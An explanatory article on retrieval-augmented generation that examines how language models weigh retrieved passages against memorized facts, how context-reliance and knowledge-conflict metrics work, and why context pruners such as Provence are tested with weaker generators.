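# How language models weigh provided context against their own memory, and why weaker models are used to test context pruning

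## Retrieval, memory and context pruning

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds text relevant to a user's question, and a language model writes the answer with that text in its prompt. This lets the model answer questions about things its training never covered, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call RAG the default way to do this. The model that writes the answer is called the generator (many papers call it the reader), and the text in its prompt is its context. The generator can also produce many facts from its trained weights, without any supplied text, and this store of facts is its parametric memory.

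A generator can answer from memory as well as from the context, which complicates testing any tool that shortens the context. Context pruning, for example, deletes parts of the retrieved text before the generator reads it. If a pruner deletes the one sentence needed to answer a question, but the generator answers correctly from memory, an accuracy test won't detect the mistake. In *Provence*, Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) tested a pruner of the same name mainly with a "weaker" generator, reasoning that such a model relies more on its context and so makes the test harder. This reasoning is plausible, but it depends on several claims that could each be false.

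### From question to answer

The question "what goes on the bottom of shepherd's pie", one of the worked examples from Chirkova and colleagues, can illustrate the whole pipeline.

A retriever searches a datastore, such as Wikipedia split into about nine million six-sentence passages. It has to be fast, so it typically encodes questions and passages separately, as lists of numbers. It needs to encode the passages only once, so each new question requires little more than a comparison. The retriever might then return fifty candidate passages.

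A reranker next reads the question together with each candidate and scores the candidate's relevance. Joint reading takes more computation than separate encoding but usually ranks more accurately, according to *XProvence* (2026), a multilingual successor to Provence. Because of the extra computation, the reranker scores only fifty of the nine million passages and passes on the best five.

The pruner deletes text within those five passages. One comes from an article on shepherd's pie and includes a sentence about early cookery books, in which cooks lined the sides and bottom of the dish with mashed potato. The rest describes related dishes: Cumberland pie, a vegetarian "shepherdess pie", a Dutch stew, and Quebec's pâté chinois, which has ground beef on the bottom. The Provence pruner kept only the title and the cookery-book sentence. The generator then reads the question and the remaining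 text and writes its answer, here "mashed potato".

The cookery-book sentence is the evidence, the part of the context that supports the correct answer. The other sentences are noise. A whole passage that looks relevant but doesn't support the answer is a distractor.

In newer "agentic" systems, the generator decides when to search and what to search for. These systems have the same stages, as Tang and colleagues point out, and differ only in what controls them.

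### Answers that need no reading

Language models can answer some questions without retrieval. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained a model to answer from the question alone, a task they called closed-book question answering. A model's closed-book accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly this way.

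In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) examined where models' knowledge comes from using nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining text is public. They searched that text for the answers to Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries, and found supporting documents for 66.2% of the questions, including "What is the main artery that takes blood from the heart to the body?" On the remaining questions, a model of 1.9 billion parameters was right 0.8% of the time. In all but the smallest models, accuracy without provided context was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in one to five.

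When a model's training text is secret, a subject's fame can roughly indicate how often it appears in that text. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that larger models have better recall of facts about well-known subjects but hardly better recall about obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions whose subjects had the fewest page views, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

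Models can answer a much larger share of ordinary test questions from memory. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions with no documents and LLaMA-3.1 answered 49. Five models in *When Context Misleads* (2026) reached about 35% on Natural Questions and more than 60% on TriviaQA. A correct answer in a RAG test may therefore come from memory or from the retrieved documents, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that ordinary pretraining text already covers the facts that the questions ask for, so removing copies of the test from the training data would not solve this problem.

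Context can still greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on multiple-choice questions from 42.3% to 98.6% by giving it clean documents. That is close to a best case, because a language model wrote each document from a test question and its answer.

### Why people prune, and how pruning fails

Long contexts are expensive, use more memory and take longer to process, and Do, Tran and colleagues (2026) give these reasons for their sentence pruner in *EnComp*. The time saved by pruning depends on how many questions the hardware processes at once. After removing about half the context, Chirkova and colleagues measured generation 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast for single questions and about twice as fast for 256 questions together.

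Pruning can also raise accuracy, because irrelevant text lowers it. One 1.9-billion-parameter model tested by Gu and colleagues answered 49.2% of Natural Questions correctly when given only the passage containing the answer. Adding four distractors between that passage and the question lowered its accuracy to 37.8%.

A pruner can err by deleting evidence or by keeping noise. Provence estimates the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) is worth keeping, and the user controls the trade-off between the two errors by choosing a threshold. A higher threshold removes more noise but is also more likely to delete evidence.

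LongLLMLingua, another pruner, made both errors on the shepherd's pie passage. It deleted the cookery-book sentence and left the related dishes almost untouched, so the only bottom layer the text still mentioned was the ground beef in pâté chinois.

Pruning can also remove evidence in less obvious ways. For the question "what was the tower of london originally used for", Provence kept only a sentence about monarchs using the royal castle to imprison people, and deleted the one explaining that holding prisoners was originally incidental. Chirkova and colleagues present this as picking the most relevant sentence, and that sentence does include the words "royal castle". Still, a generator that relies on the pruned text could easily answer "a prison", while one that has memorized enough English history probably would not.

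### Sentences, tokens and summaries

Compression is the general word for any shortening of the context. Its main forms differ in what they can break.

Sentence pruners keep or drop whole sentences, so the remaining text is readable and faithful to the source. The extractive version of RECOMP encodes each sentence separately and keeps a fixed number of those closest to the question. When set to keep three sentences for the shepherd's pie question, it kept the evidence but also included the vegetarian pie and the Dutch stew to reach three. Provence processes the question and the whole passage together and can keep any number of sentences, including none. It scores each token, then keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens score above a threshold.

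Token pruners delete individual words. LLMLingua2 deletes words it classifies as redundant, without using the question. On the pie passage, it reduced the evidence to a string ending "lined mashed potato mashed potato crust top". It kept the word "bottom" in the description of pâté chinois but deleted it from the sentence where it mattered. The question was about the bottom, but LLMLingua2 had no way to take that into account.

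Summarizers write new text, which is slow and can introduce facts that are not in the source. The abstractive version of RECOMP produced a sentence that put mashed potato on the bottom, as the question required, but it returned nothing for the Tower of London. Chirkova and colleagues timed this summarizer at 499 seconds for 50 questions with their retrieved passages, compared with 25 seconds for Provence run as a separate step. Provence can also share a single pass with the reranker, so pruning adds almost no time.

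### How researchers score answers

Exact match is the oldest of the common scores, and the name covers two different tests. *EncouRAGe* (2025) uses the strict version, in which the generated text must equal the reference answer. Other papers only require the reference answer to appear somewhere in the output. Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) call this looser test "match" in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*.

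Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the share of generated tokens that are in the reference, recall *R* is the share of reference tokens that the model generated, and

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An example from *SyllabusQA* (Fernandez, Scarlatos and Lan, 2024) shows that word-overlap F1 can be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. The reference is "The final exam is on Dec 14", and a model answers "The final exam will be on Dec 15". This wrong answer gets an F1 of 0.67, because five words overlap out of eight generated and seven in the reference. The correct answer "Dec 14" gets 0.44.

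Using a language model as judge avoids this problem. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, and marks the generated answer right or wrong. Current papers often report a judge's score beside a string match, as *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) does. Either score can be the higher one. Gu and colleagues tested a 1.9-billion-parameter model on passages that contained the answer, and found the judge's score 2.4 points below exact match on Natural Questions and 6.8 points above it on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. A gap of a few points between two pruners therefore means little unless both were scored the same way.

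### The question sets

Five sets of questions come up repeatedly in research on pruning.

- **Natural Questions** consists of real Google queries with short answers, mostly about well-known subjects.
- **PopQA** has 14,000 questions that Mallen and colleagues generated from a database of facts, with Wikipedia page views as a measure of fame. Some papers, among them *CQC-RAG* (2026), use only the 1,399 questions whose subjects get fewer than 100 views a month.
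- **HotpotQA** asks questions meant to need two Wikipedia passages. In its common "distractor" form, which *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) describes, each question comes with ten.
- **MuSiQue** chains two to four simple questions into one, with 20 paragraphs for each, a count given in *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026).
- **SyllabusQA** has 5,078 questions about 63 real course syllabi.

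The datasets differ in how easily a model can answer from memory or by guessing. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) showed that HotpotQA questions often have shortcuts. One question asks for the satirical novel that the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was best known for. The passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without first working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The MuSiQue dataset excludes chains of questions that a strong model could answer without the context or without the earlier steps. This filtering used models from 2021, and a current model may well remember facts that those models did not.

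A model's score without documents can reflect the format of a dataset's answers as well as the model's knowledge. Misrahi and colleagues class SyllabusQA as "context-critical" because hardly any model will have learned the grading rules of a particular course, but their 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 40% on it with no documents and only 26% with them. The mix of answers is a likely explanation. About a seventh of the questions call for yes or no, and for another seventh the reference answer is "No/insufficient information", which is a natural reply from a model that has no syllabus.

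### The case for testing with a weak generator

Chirkova and colleagues state the greater reliance on context and the harder test, in a footnote, without spelling out the steps between them. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. A weaker generator depends more on its context than a stronger one does.
2. When pruning deletes evidence, a stronger generator more often still answers correctly, from memory.
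3. The weaker generator's gain from reduced noise does not cancel its loss from deleted evidence.

If all three hold, a pruner's mistakes show most clearly with a weak generator.

A hypothetical example shows the role of the third premise. Suppose a pruner deletes the evidence for 10 questions out of 100, and that both generators answered all 10 correctly from the full text. The strong generator recalls six of the answers from memory and loses four, while the weak one recalls two and loses eight. Each lost answer counts as damage, meaning a right answer that became wrong. Each recalled answer is a silent evidence loss, which the accuracy score misses. On these 10 questions, the weak generator is better at detecting deleted evidence because it shows twice as much damage. But the pruner also removed noise from the text for the other 90 questions. Suppose this corrects one wrong answer for the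 strong generator and five for the weak one. Accuracy then falls by three points for both, so the weak generator's score is no better than the strong one's at revealing the lost evidence.

"Weaker" is also ambiguous. A weaker generator may have less parametric memory, poorer reading skill, or both, and the argument holds only if its memory is poor but its reading is adequate. The smallest models tested by Gu and colleagues, with 561 million parameters, had almost no memory of the answers to Natural Questions. But they got only about 2% of the questions right even when given the passage containing the answer, so a pruner that removed the answer could hardly lower their score. Poor reading also casts doubt on the third premise. When Misrahi and colleagues mixed random abstracts into the context of biomedical questions, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was more sensitive to the noise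 than models with 7 and 8 billion, so models like it stand to gain the most when a pruner removes noise.

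## What relying on context means and how it is measured

Saying that a weaker generator "relies more on contexts" can mean at least four things. The generator may *need* the context because its memory does not contain the answer. It may be able to *use* the context by finding the answer there and stating it correctly. It may *follow* the context rather than its memory when the two conflict. Or it may *comply* with an instruction to answer only from the context.

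A model can do one of these without the others. A tiny model that has memorized nothing and processes text poorly needs the context but can't use it. A large model may have memorized almost every answer, and so rarely need the context, but still repeat a false statement from it because it gives the text more weight than its memory.

Need and use matter most in a test of a pruner, because a generator with a good memory or poor reading skill loses little accuracy when the pruner deletes evidence. Preference matters when the remaining text points to a wrong answer. For instance, given LongLLMLingua's version of the shepherd's pie passage, a generator that remembered mashed potato would have had to choose between that answer and the text's ground beef. Obedience could even prevent memory from hiding a pruner's mistakes, because a perfectly obedient generator would no longer give the answer once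 the evidence was gone.

### Needing the context

The usual measure of need is the gain from context:

gain = accuracy with context − closed-book accuracy

Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026), in *TILES*, measured this gain for five models on 42 tasks involving business software, with passages from one customer's document collection as the context. The gain was larger on tasks that needed the context more, as it should be if it measures need. It averaged 64.3 points on tasks whose answers existed only inside the customer's systems and 18.1 points on tasks that public documentation could answer. On tasks whose prompts already contained everything necessary, it was 0.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

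Comparing gains between models is harder because the models start from different scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, gained 38.2 points from a starting score of 43.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest, gained 24.4 points from 65.9%. Haiku had more room to improve. It gained 68% of the points it could have gained before reaching 100%, and Opus gained 72%. By this measure, Haiku was no better than Opus at using the context, although it needed it more. The benchmark is small, and the company that built it also sells the system that supplies the context.

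Relative gains have the opposite problem, because they can be large when both scores are tiny. A rise from 0.5% to 2% quadruples a model's accuracy but adds only 1.5 points. Gu and colleagues found that the relative improvement from a passage containing the answer was smaller, on average, for larger models, and concluded that smaller models benefit more. But the smallest models in that study scored that low.

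A model can gain little from provided context even when it doesn't already know the answers. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), retrieved literature raised Gemma 4's mean score on 250 questions about nuclear fusion from 34.7 to 48.5, but raised GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to 63.9, still 36 points short of a perfect score. GPT-5.4 may have remembered most of what the literature offered, or the literature may not have contained what it was missing.

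The gain is also a net figure. Let *k* be the model's closed-book accuracy, *u* the share of unknown questions that it answers correctly once it has the context, and *d* the share of known questions that it then gets wrong. The gain is

gain = (1 − *k*)*u* − *kd*

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured all three quantities. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters knew the answers to 18.5% of the questions. When given a passage containing the answer, it correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it hadn't known, but gave wrong answers to 41.6% of those it had known. The gain was therefore 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, or about 4.2 points. With passages from an ordinary retriever, the same calculation gave a loss of about 3 points. A gain near zero can mean that the context made no difference, or that it helped and harmed equally.

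### Finding and using the answer

Accuracy on unknown questions when the passage contains the answer, *u* in the formula above, is a fairly direct measure of context use. The model has already failed these questions without the passage, so memory is unlikely to explain its success. Pandey's smallest model, with 360 million parameters, needed context for nearly every question because it answered only 1.3% from memory, but it answered none of the others when given the passage.

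Pandey's figures probably understate how well such models can read. He selected passages by whether they contained the answer string, but a passage can mention an answer without supporting it. He also reduced the models' weights to 4-bit precision and scored by exact match. Counting verbose and partial answers as correct would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. With the passage, that model answered about 23% of all questions, known and unknown, correctly. This is less than half the rate of the much smaller nanochat model that Gu and colleagues tested with a single answer passage. Measured reading skill evidently depends heavily on the passages and the scoring.

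Tests can also keep memory out by using invented facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones. Rules kept the new text coherent, so events stayed in order and the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models did worse with the fictitious versions. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7 points on these questions and also lost 7 points on questions that only required finding a stated fact.

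When the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiarity seems to make the text itself easier to work with. A reading score on well-known subjects therefore partly reflects memory as well as use of the context, even if the model never recalls the answer outright.

Signals from inside the model may not show whether it used the passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that, on five of six models, signals measured while the context was in the prompt did no better than chance at telling claims from memory apart from claims based on the context. Its proposed explanation is that a supporting passage adds little when a model is already confident, so both kinds of claim look alike once the passage is there. The useful information was in the model's predictions before it saw the context and in how much the context changed them. Even a closed-book check was imperfect, because the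 models still produced the relevant value without any context for 10% to 60% of the claims classed as context-based.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that keeping a test's question fixed and varying only the context separates what a model already knows from what it reads in the context.

### Preferring the context in a conflict

To measure preference, researchers create a knowledge conflict, in which the context states something different from what the model remembers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, did this by swapping names. For the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", they took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany and changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and sorted its new answers into three groups: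 the original answer (Germany), the substitute (Taiwan) and anything else. If *p*ₒ is the share of original answers and *p*ₛ the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

A ratio of 0 means the model never gave the original answer, and a ratio of 1 means it never gave the substitute.

The ratio leaves out the "other" answers, which can change the ranking of two models. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, recorded what six models did when their own closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong. Two of them responded as follows:

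| Answer given | GPT-4o | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 32.7% | 20.8% |
| The document's | 60.8% | 52.9% |
| Neither | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| Memorization ratio | 35% | 28% |

GPT-4o gave the document's answer more often than Llama-3 did, even though Llama-3's lower ratio suggests a stronger preference for the document. Llama-3's ratio is low because, when it changed its answer, it often gave a third one instead of the document's.

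Some "other" answers are also misclassified. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of them and found that 8 were variants of the original or substitute answer that failed the exact-match test, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". Nearly half were answers the model made up. For these reasons, the three shares are more informative than the ratio alone.

Preference may also matter less in practice than the number of papers about it suggests. Augenstein reviews her group's work in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025) and notes that knowledge conflicts are rare in text from real searches, and that synthetic tests exaggerate their effect.

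### When ignorance looks like deference

A more serious problem with the memorization ratio is that a model can give the supplied answer either because it follows the text over its memory or because it has no answer in memory. The filter that Longpre and colleagues used doesn't separate these cases. A model that answers "Germany" from a passage containing that word can extract the answer from the text, but it may not have had the answer in memory beforehand.

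In an invented example, two models answer the same 100 conflict questions. Model A knows the original answers to 90 of them, and model B knows 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **All 100 questions** | | |
| Remembered answer | 30 | 5 |
| Supplied answer | 60 | 85 |
| Other answer | 10 | 10 |
| Memorization ratio | 33% | 5.6% |
| **Known questions only** | 90 questions | 10 questions |
| Remembered answer | 30 | 5 |
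| Supplied answer | 54 | 5 |
| Other answer | 6 | 0 |
| Memorization ratio | 36% | 50% |

Across all 100 questions, B appears to rely on the context far more than A does, but only because it has fewer remembered answers. It had none for 90 of the questions, and it gave the supplied answer on 80 of those. These 80 answers lowered its ratio even though they involved no conflict between memory and context. On the other 10 questions, B gave its remembered answer half the time, more often than A did.

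Restricting the comparison to known questions removes this error but introduces two other problems. The first is that ten questions are too few for a precise estimate. With 5 remembered answers out of 10, a 95% confidence interval for B's ratio runs from about 19% to 81%. Pandey's smallest model had the same problem, with only 11 known questions. The second is that the models have different known questions. B's ten are probably about famous subjects, and A may answer from memory just as often as B on those subjects. Comparing the models only on the known questions they share would be fairer.

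This confound may explain part of a result from Longpre and colleagues. Their generator, a T5 model trained on Natural Questions, had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on its training questions, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers never appeared in the training set. The model may have given more weight to the passages for the second group, but it's at least as plausible that it had memorized fewer of the answers.

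Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. They computed a separate ratio for each question by varying its context, and noted that the questions with the lowest ratios, between 0 and 0.2, include some whose original answer the model may not know. In these cases, they write, the ratio "cannot distinguish between the model behavior for these difficult queries". A recall test without conflicting text remedies this, and in *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran one on 31 models.

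A model can defer to a passage while still having a different answer available from memory. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. One training example asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania, with "Ukraine" changed to "Brazil" in the passage. The model should answer "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. On altered test passages, it gave the altered answer 84.9% of the time, and its two answers were identical in only 18.5% of cases.

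The context can also change the second answer, which is supposed to come from memory alone. Asked about a man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, the model gave Scott Disick as its remembered answer when the passage was about Jonathan Cheban, and Kanye West when the passage named Jason Momoa instead.

Whether a model points out a conflict offers a little more evidence. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) uses the term "flagged adoption" for cases where the model points out the conflict but still gives the document's answer, which is hard to explain by ignorance. The more common pattern was "silent adoption", where the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict, and this fits both explanations.

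### Persuasion and susceptibility

The memorization ratio counts only final answers, so it misses changes in the probability the model assigns to each answer. It also applies only when the context conflicts with the model's memory. Du and colleagues proposed two scores that use the full probability distribution over answers and work with any context, including one that agrees with the model's memory.

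The persuasion score describes one context *c* and one question *q* about a particular subject:

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) · log [ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers *a*. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the model's answers given this context with its answers averaged over contexts. A score of 0 means the context made no difference.

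The susceptibility score keeps the question fixed and averages persuasion over contexts:

χ(*q*) = Σ꜀ *p*(*c*) · ψ(*c*, *q*)

This score equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the model's answer from learning which context it received. It ranges from 0 to the entropy of the answers, which it reaches when the context fully determines what the model answers. With natural logarithms, both scores are measured in nats.

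Suppose the question is the capital of Slovenia, and there are two equally likely contexts, one naming Ljubljana and the other Oz. A receptive model gives 90% probability to whichever city the text names and 10% to the other. Its average is then 50% for each city, and either context has a persuasion score of

0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats,

so its susceptibility is also 0.37, out of a possible 0.69. A stubborn model gives Ljubljana 99% after the true statement and still 90% after the false one. Its susceptibility is about 0.02.

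Because *p*(*a* | *q*) is an average over contexts and not the closed-book distribution, the choice of contexts affects the result. If every context moved the model equally strongly toward the same false answer, susceptibility would be zero, even though every context had influenced the model. Du and colleagues mentioned each subject in only six of the 600 contexts they used for each type of question, so their averages are taken mostly over statements about other subjects. They also approximated the answer distribution by the model's next-token distribution, which can't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token.

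Neither score depends on which answer is correct, and neither separates ignorance from deference. A high susceptibility can mean either that the model favors the text over its memory or that it has no memory of the subject. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real subjects had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of 122 types of open question, as expected if memory makes a model harder to persuade. A low susceptibility can also mean either that the model has a firm memory or that it reads too poorly for the text to affect it. Du and colleagues suggest poor reading as a reason why emphatic wording persuaded their smallest models less than medium-sized ones. Like the memorization ratio, both scores therefore need an accompanying closed-book test and reading test.

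### Obeying an instruction to use only the context

Some models can find an answer in a text but don't reliably stick to the text when told to. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first collected each model's answers from memory, asking in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. They then gave the model passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, one absurd passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

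Models copied a sentence from a passage almost as well when the passage contradicted their memory as when it agreed. But every model did worse with a contradicting passage when told to answer questions only from the passage, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when the contradiction was absurd. The second task was also multiple-choice, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model that copies text accurately won't necessarily follow an instruction to answer only from that text.

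GPT-5.2 also had trouble with the reverse instruction, to answer from memory alone. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. The model relied on its context too little or too much, depending on the instruction and the passage.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, combined both instructions in one measure. They gave a model a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", and asked where Paris is, once with the instruction to listen only to the context and once with the instruction to ignore it. The model gets credit only if it answers "England" the first time and "France" the second. For *N* pairs of context and question, pair accuracy is

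PairAcc = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the model gives the context's answer when told to use the context, *y*ᵢ is 1 if it gives the remembered answer when told to ignore the context, and both are otherwise 0. A model that always follows the text scores 100% on the first instruction but has a pair accuracy of zero. After training for this task, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma reached 85% to 95%.

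Minder and colleagues divide the task into recalling an answer, reading an answer from the context and deciding between them, so low pair accuracy can come from a failure at any of these steps. A model that has never learned where Paris is will fail even if it understands both instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in small models by separately measuring how well they can do a task and how often they give the usual answer when instructed to give a different one.

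The wording of the prompt can also have very little effect. Pandey told a model with 3 billion parameters to use the retrieved passages only if they helped and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. It scored 12.5%, compared with 12.0% when told to answer from the passages. With no passages, it scored 19.5%.

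## When models follow a document against their own memory

Studies of knowledge conflicts have reached opposite conclusions. Generators tested in 2021 often stuck to what they had memorized, while the chat models of 2023 accepted nearly any false passage that was well written. Current models accept a single unsupported false sentence, but several reject it when told to use their own knowledge.

For a pruning test, these results matter when the remaining text points to a wrong answer, as LongLLMLingua's did for the shepherd's pie question.

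### Changing a name in the passage

In the name-swapping test by Longpre and colleagues, the T5 generator was trained on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) cites their main result, that the generator gave the original answer 17% of the time, the substitute 47% of the time, and another answer the remaining 36%. A second generator, trained on questions about news articles, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

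Part of this reliance on memory came from training. The retrieved passage often lacked the answer, so the generator could do better by memorizing answers than by relying on the passage. The memorization ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues trained on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer even less often, and fell when they trained on passages that always contained it. Adding altered passages to the training data also cut the ratio on training questions, from 29.5% to 2.6%. The retrained generator was more accurate on unaltered passages too, at least when the answer was new to it (40.0%, up from 32.9%).

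An altered passage can also contain signs that something is wrong. When a name replaced a date or number, the generator kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. Even swapping one city for another leaves such signs. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument.

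### Writing a passage to support the false answer

Xie and colleagues wanted conflicting text without such clues. They first asked a model a question with no context and had it write its answer with supporting background. When asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France, for example, the model answered Paris and described the city's history. They then chose a different answer, Néma, and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. The passage describes Néma's royal palace and museums and cites the French government's website.

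An example stayed in the test only if a separate model confirmed that each passage supported its answer and the tested model repeated its original answer when shown its own background text. In the final test, the model chose among its original answer, the new answer and "uncertain". The original answer always came from the model's memory, but it could be wrong.

When the passages had only a name swapped, the models tended to keep their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. The same models nearly always switched to the passages' answers when ChatGPT had written the passages from scratch. With two such passages in the prompt, eight models had memorization ratios of 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA. Six of the eight were below 20% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, but Vicuna-7B reached 44.9%.

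Xie and colleagues looked at 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer, and 34 had a simple explanation, such as an ambiguous passage or a common-sense fact. Both kinds of passage went to the same models, so the comparison is good evidence that the quality of the text matters. But coherence may not be the only cause, because ChatGPT's passages also offered reasons and sources for the false answer, which the edited passages lacked.

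Even a well-written passage can make a claim that is hard to believe. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues changed the correct answers in passages by different amounts and found that models adopted the new answer less often the further it was from the truth.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* found a similar pattern with professional-level questions that all five tested models could answer without documents. One question describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The right response is to drain the fluid around his heart, but the false document recommends draining the chest cavity. In a multiple-choice test, the models mostly followed such documents, although GPT-5.4 and Claude did so less than the others. The models were least likely to accept documents from FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are obvious. When asked to write something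 using the document, they pointed out a conflict for nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

The wrong answers a pruner leaves behind are likely to be plausible, because they come from real sentences on a related subject. The sentence about pâté chinois, for example, is true, and the dish resembles shepherd's pie.

### One passage or a hundred

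Chen and colleagues repeated the name-swapping test with generators that could process up to 100 passages, and replaced the answer everywhere it appeared. Their main model, Fusion-in-Decoder, encodes each passage separately and combines them all when writing the answer. With 100 passages, the memorization ratio was only 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

It would be natural to conclude that a hundred passages outweigh memory where one can't. But Chen and colleagues also gave a single passage to generators that had trained with many:

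| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Ratio on Natural Questions | Ratio on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6% | 13.6% |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The number of passages at test time made little consistent difference. The number in training mattered much more, probably for the reason Longpre and colleagues had identified. A single retrieved passage contained the answer to 48.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, while 100 passages contained it for 88.7%, so a generator trained on 100 passages had learned that the answer was usually in the text.

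The ratios may also be low because the generator's memory was poor. Chen and colleagues used the same filter as Longpre and colleagues, which didn't test closed-book recall. A closed-book T5 model trained on the same questions disagreed with Fusion-in-Decoder on 71% of Natural Questions, so the generator probably had no answer in memory for many of the altered questions.

Chen and colleagues also changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to say that the team did not win. When they negated every sentence containing the answer, the generator given 100 passages still gave that answer 71% of the time. It seems to have picked a suitable name or date from a relevant passage regardless of what the passage said about it.

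### When the passages disagree

Memory has more influence when retrieved passages contradict one another. When Chen and colleagues changed the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, the generator gave the original answer to 52% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset and the substitute to 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%.

Xie and colleagues saw a similar shift when they added a passage supporting the model's memory. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9% with two opposing passages, but 65.4% with one passage on each side. Even with two passages against its answer and one in favor, the ratio was 50.3%. They describe this as a strong confirmation bias, which seems fair for GPT-4 but less so for some other models. ChatGPT's ratio was 43.0% with one passage on each side, where an unbiased model's would be 50%.

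The order of the passages could matter more than whether they agreed with the model's memory. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second. The order had little effect on GPT-4.

Shortening a passage also weakened its influence, but only when it contradicted the model's memory. When both sides had a full passage, ChatGPT chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time. This fell to 18.8% when a bare statement of the answer replaced the opposing passage. Reducing the supporting passage to a bare answer made almost no difference. If this holds for pruned text, heavy pruning could make a generator more likely to use its memory when sources disagree, because it would remove the details that made the opposing passage convincing.

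Most of the passages may not affect the answer. In one test, Chen and colleagues left the original answer in only the three passages that received the most attention from the generator, and replaced it with a substitute in all the others. The generator still gave the original answer 69% of the time and the substitute only 12% of the time.

### How well the model knows the fact

Models are more likely to keep their remembered answer when the fact is well known, at least when something in the prompt supports it. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4's memorization ratio reached about 80% for the most popular subjects when the prompt included one passage supporting its memory and one contradicting it. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a document's answer more readily when they were less confident in their own, as measured by the probability they had assigned it.

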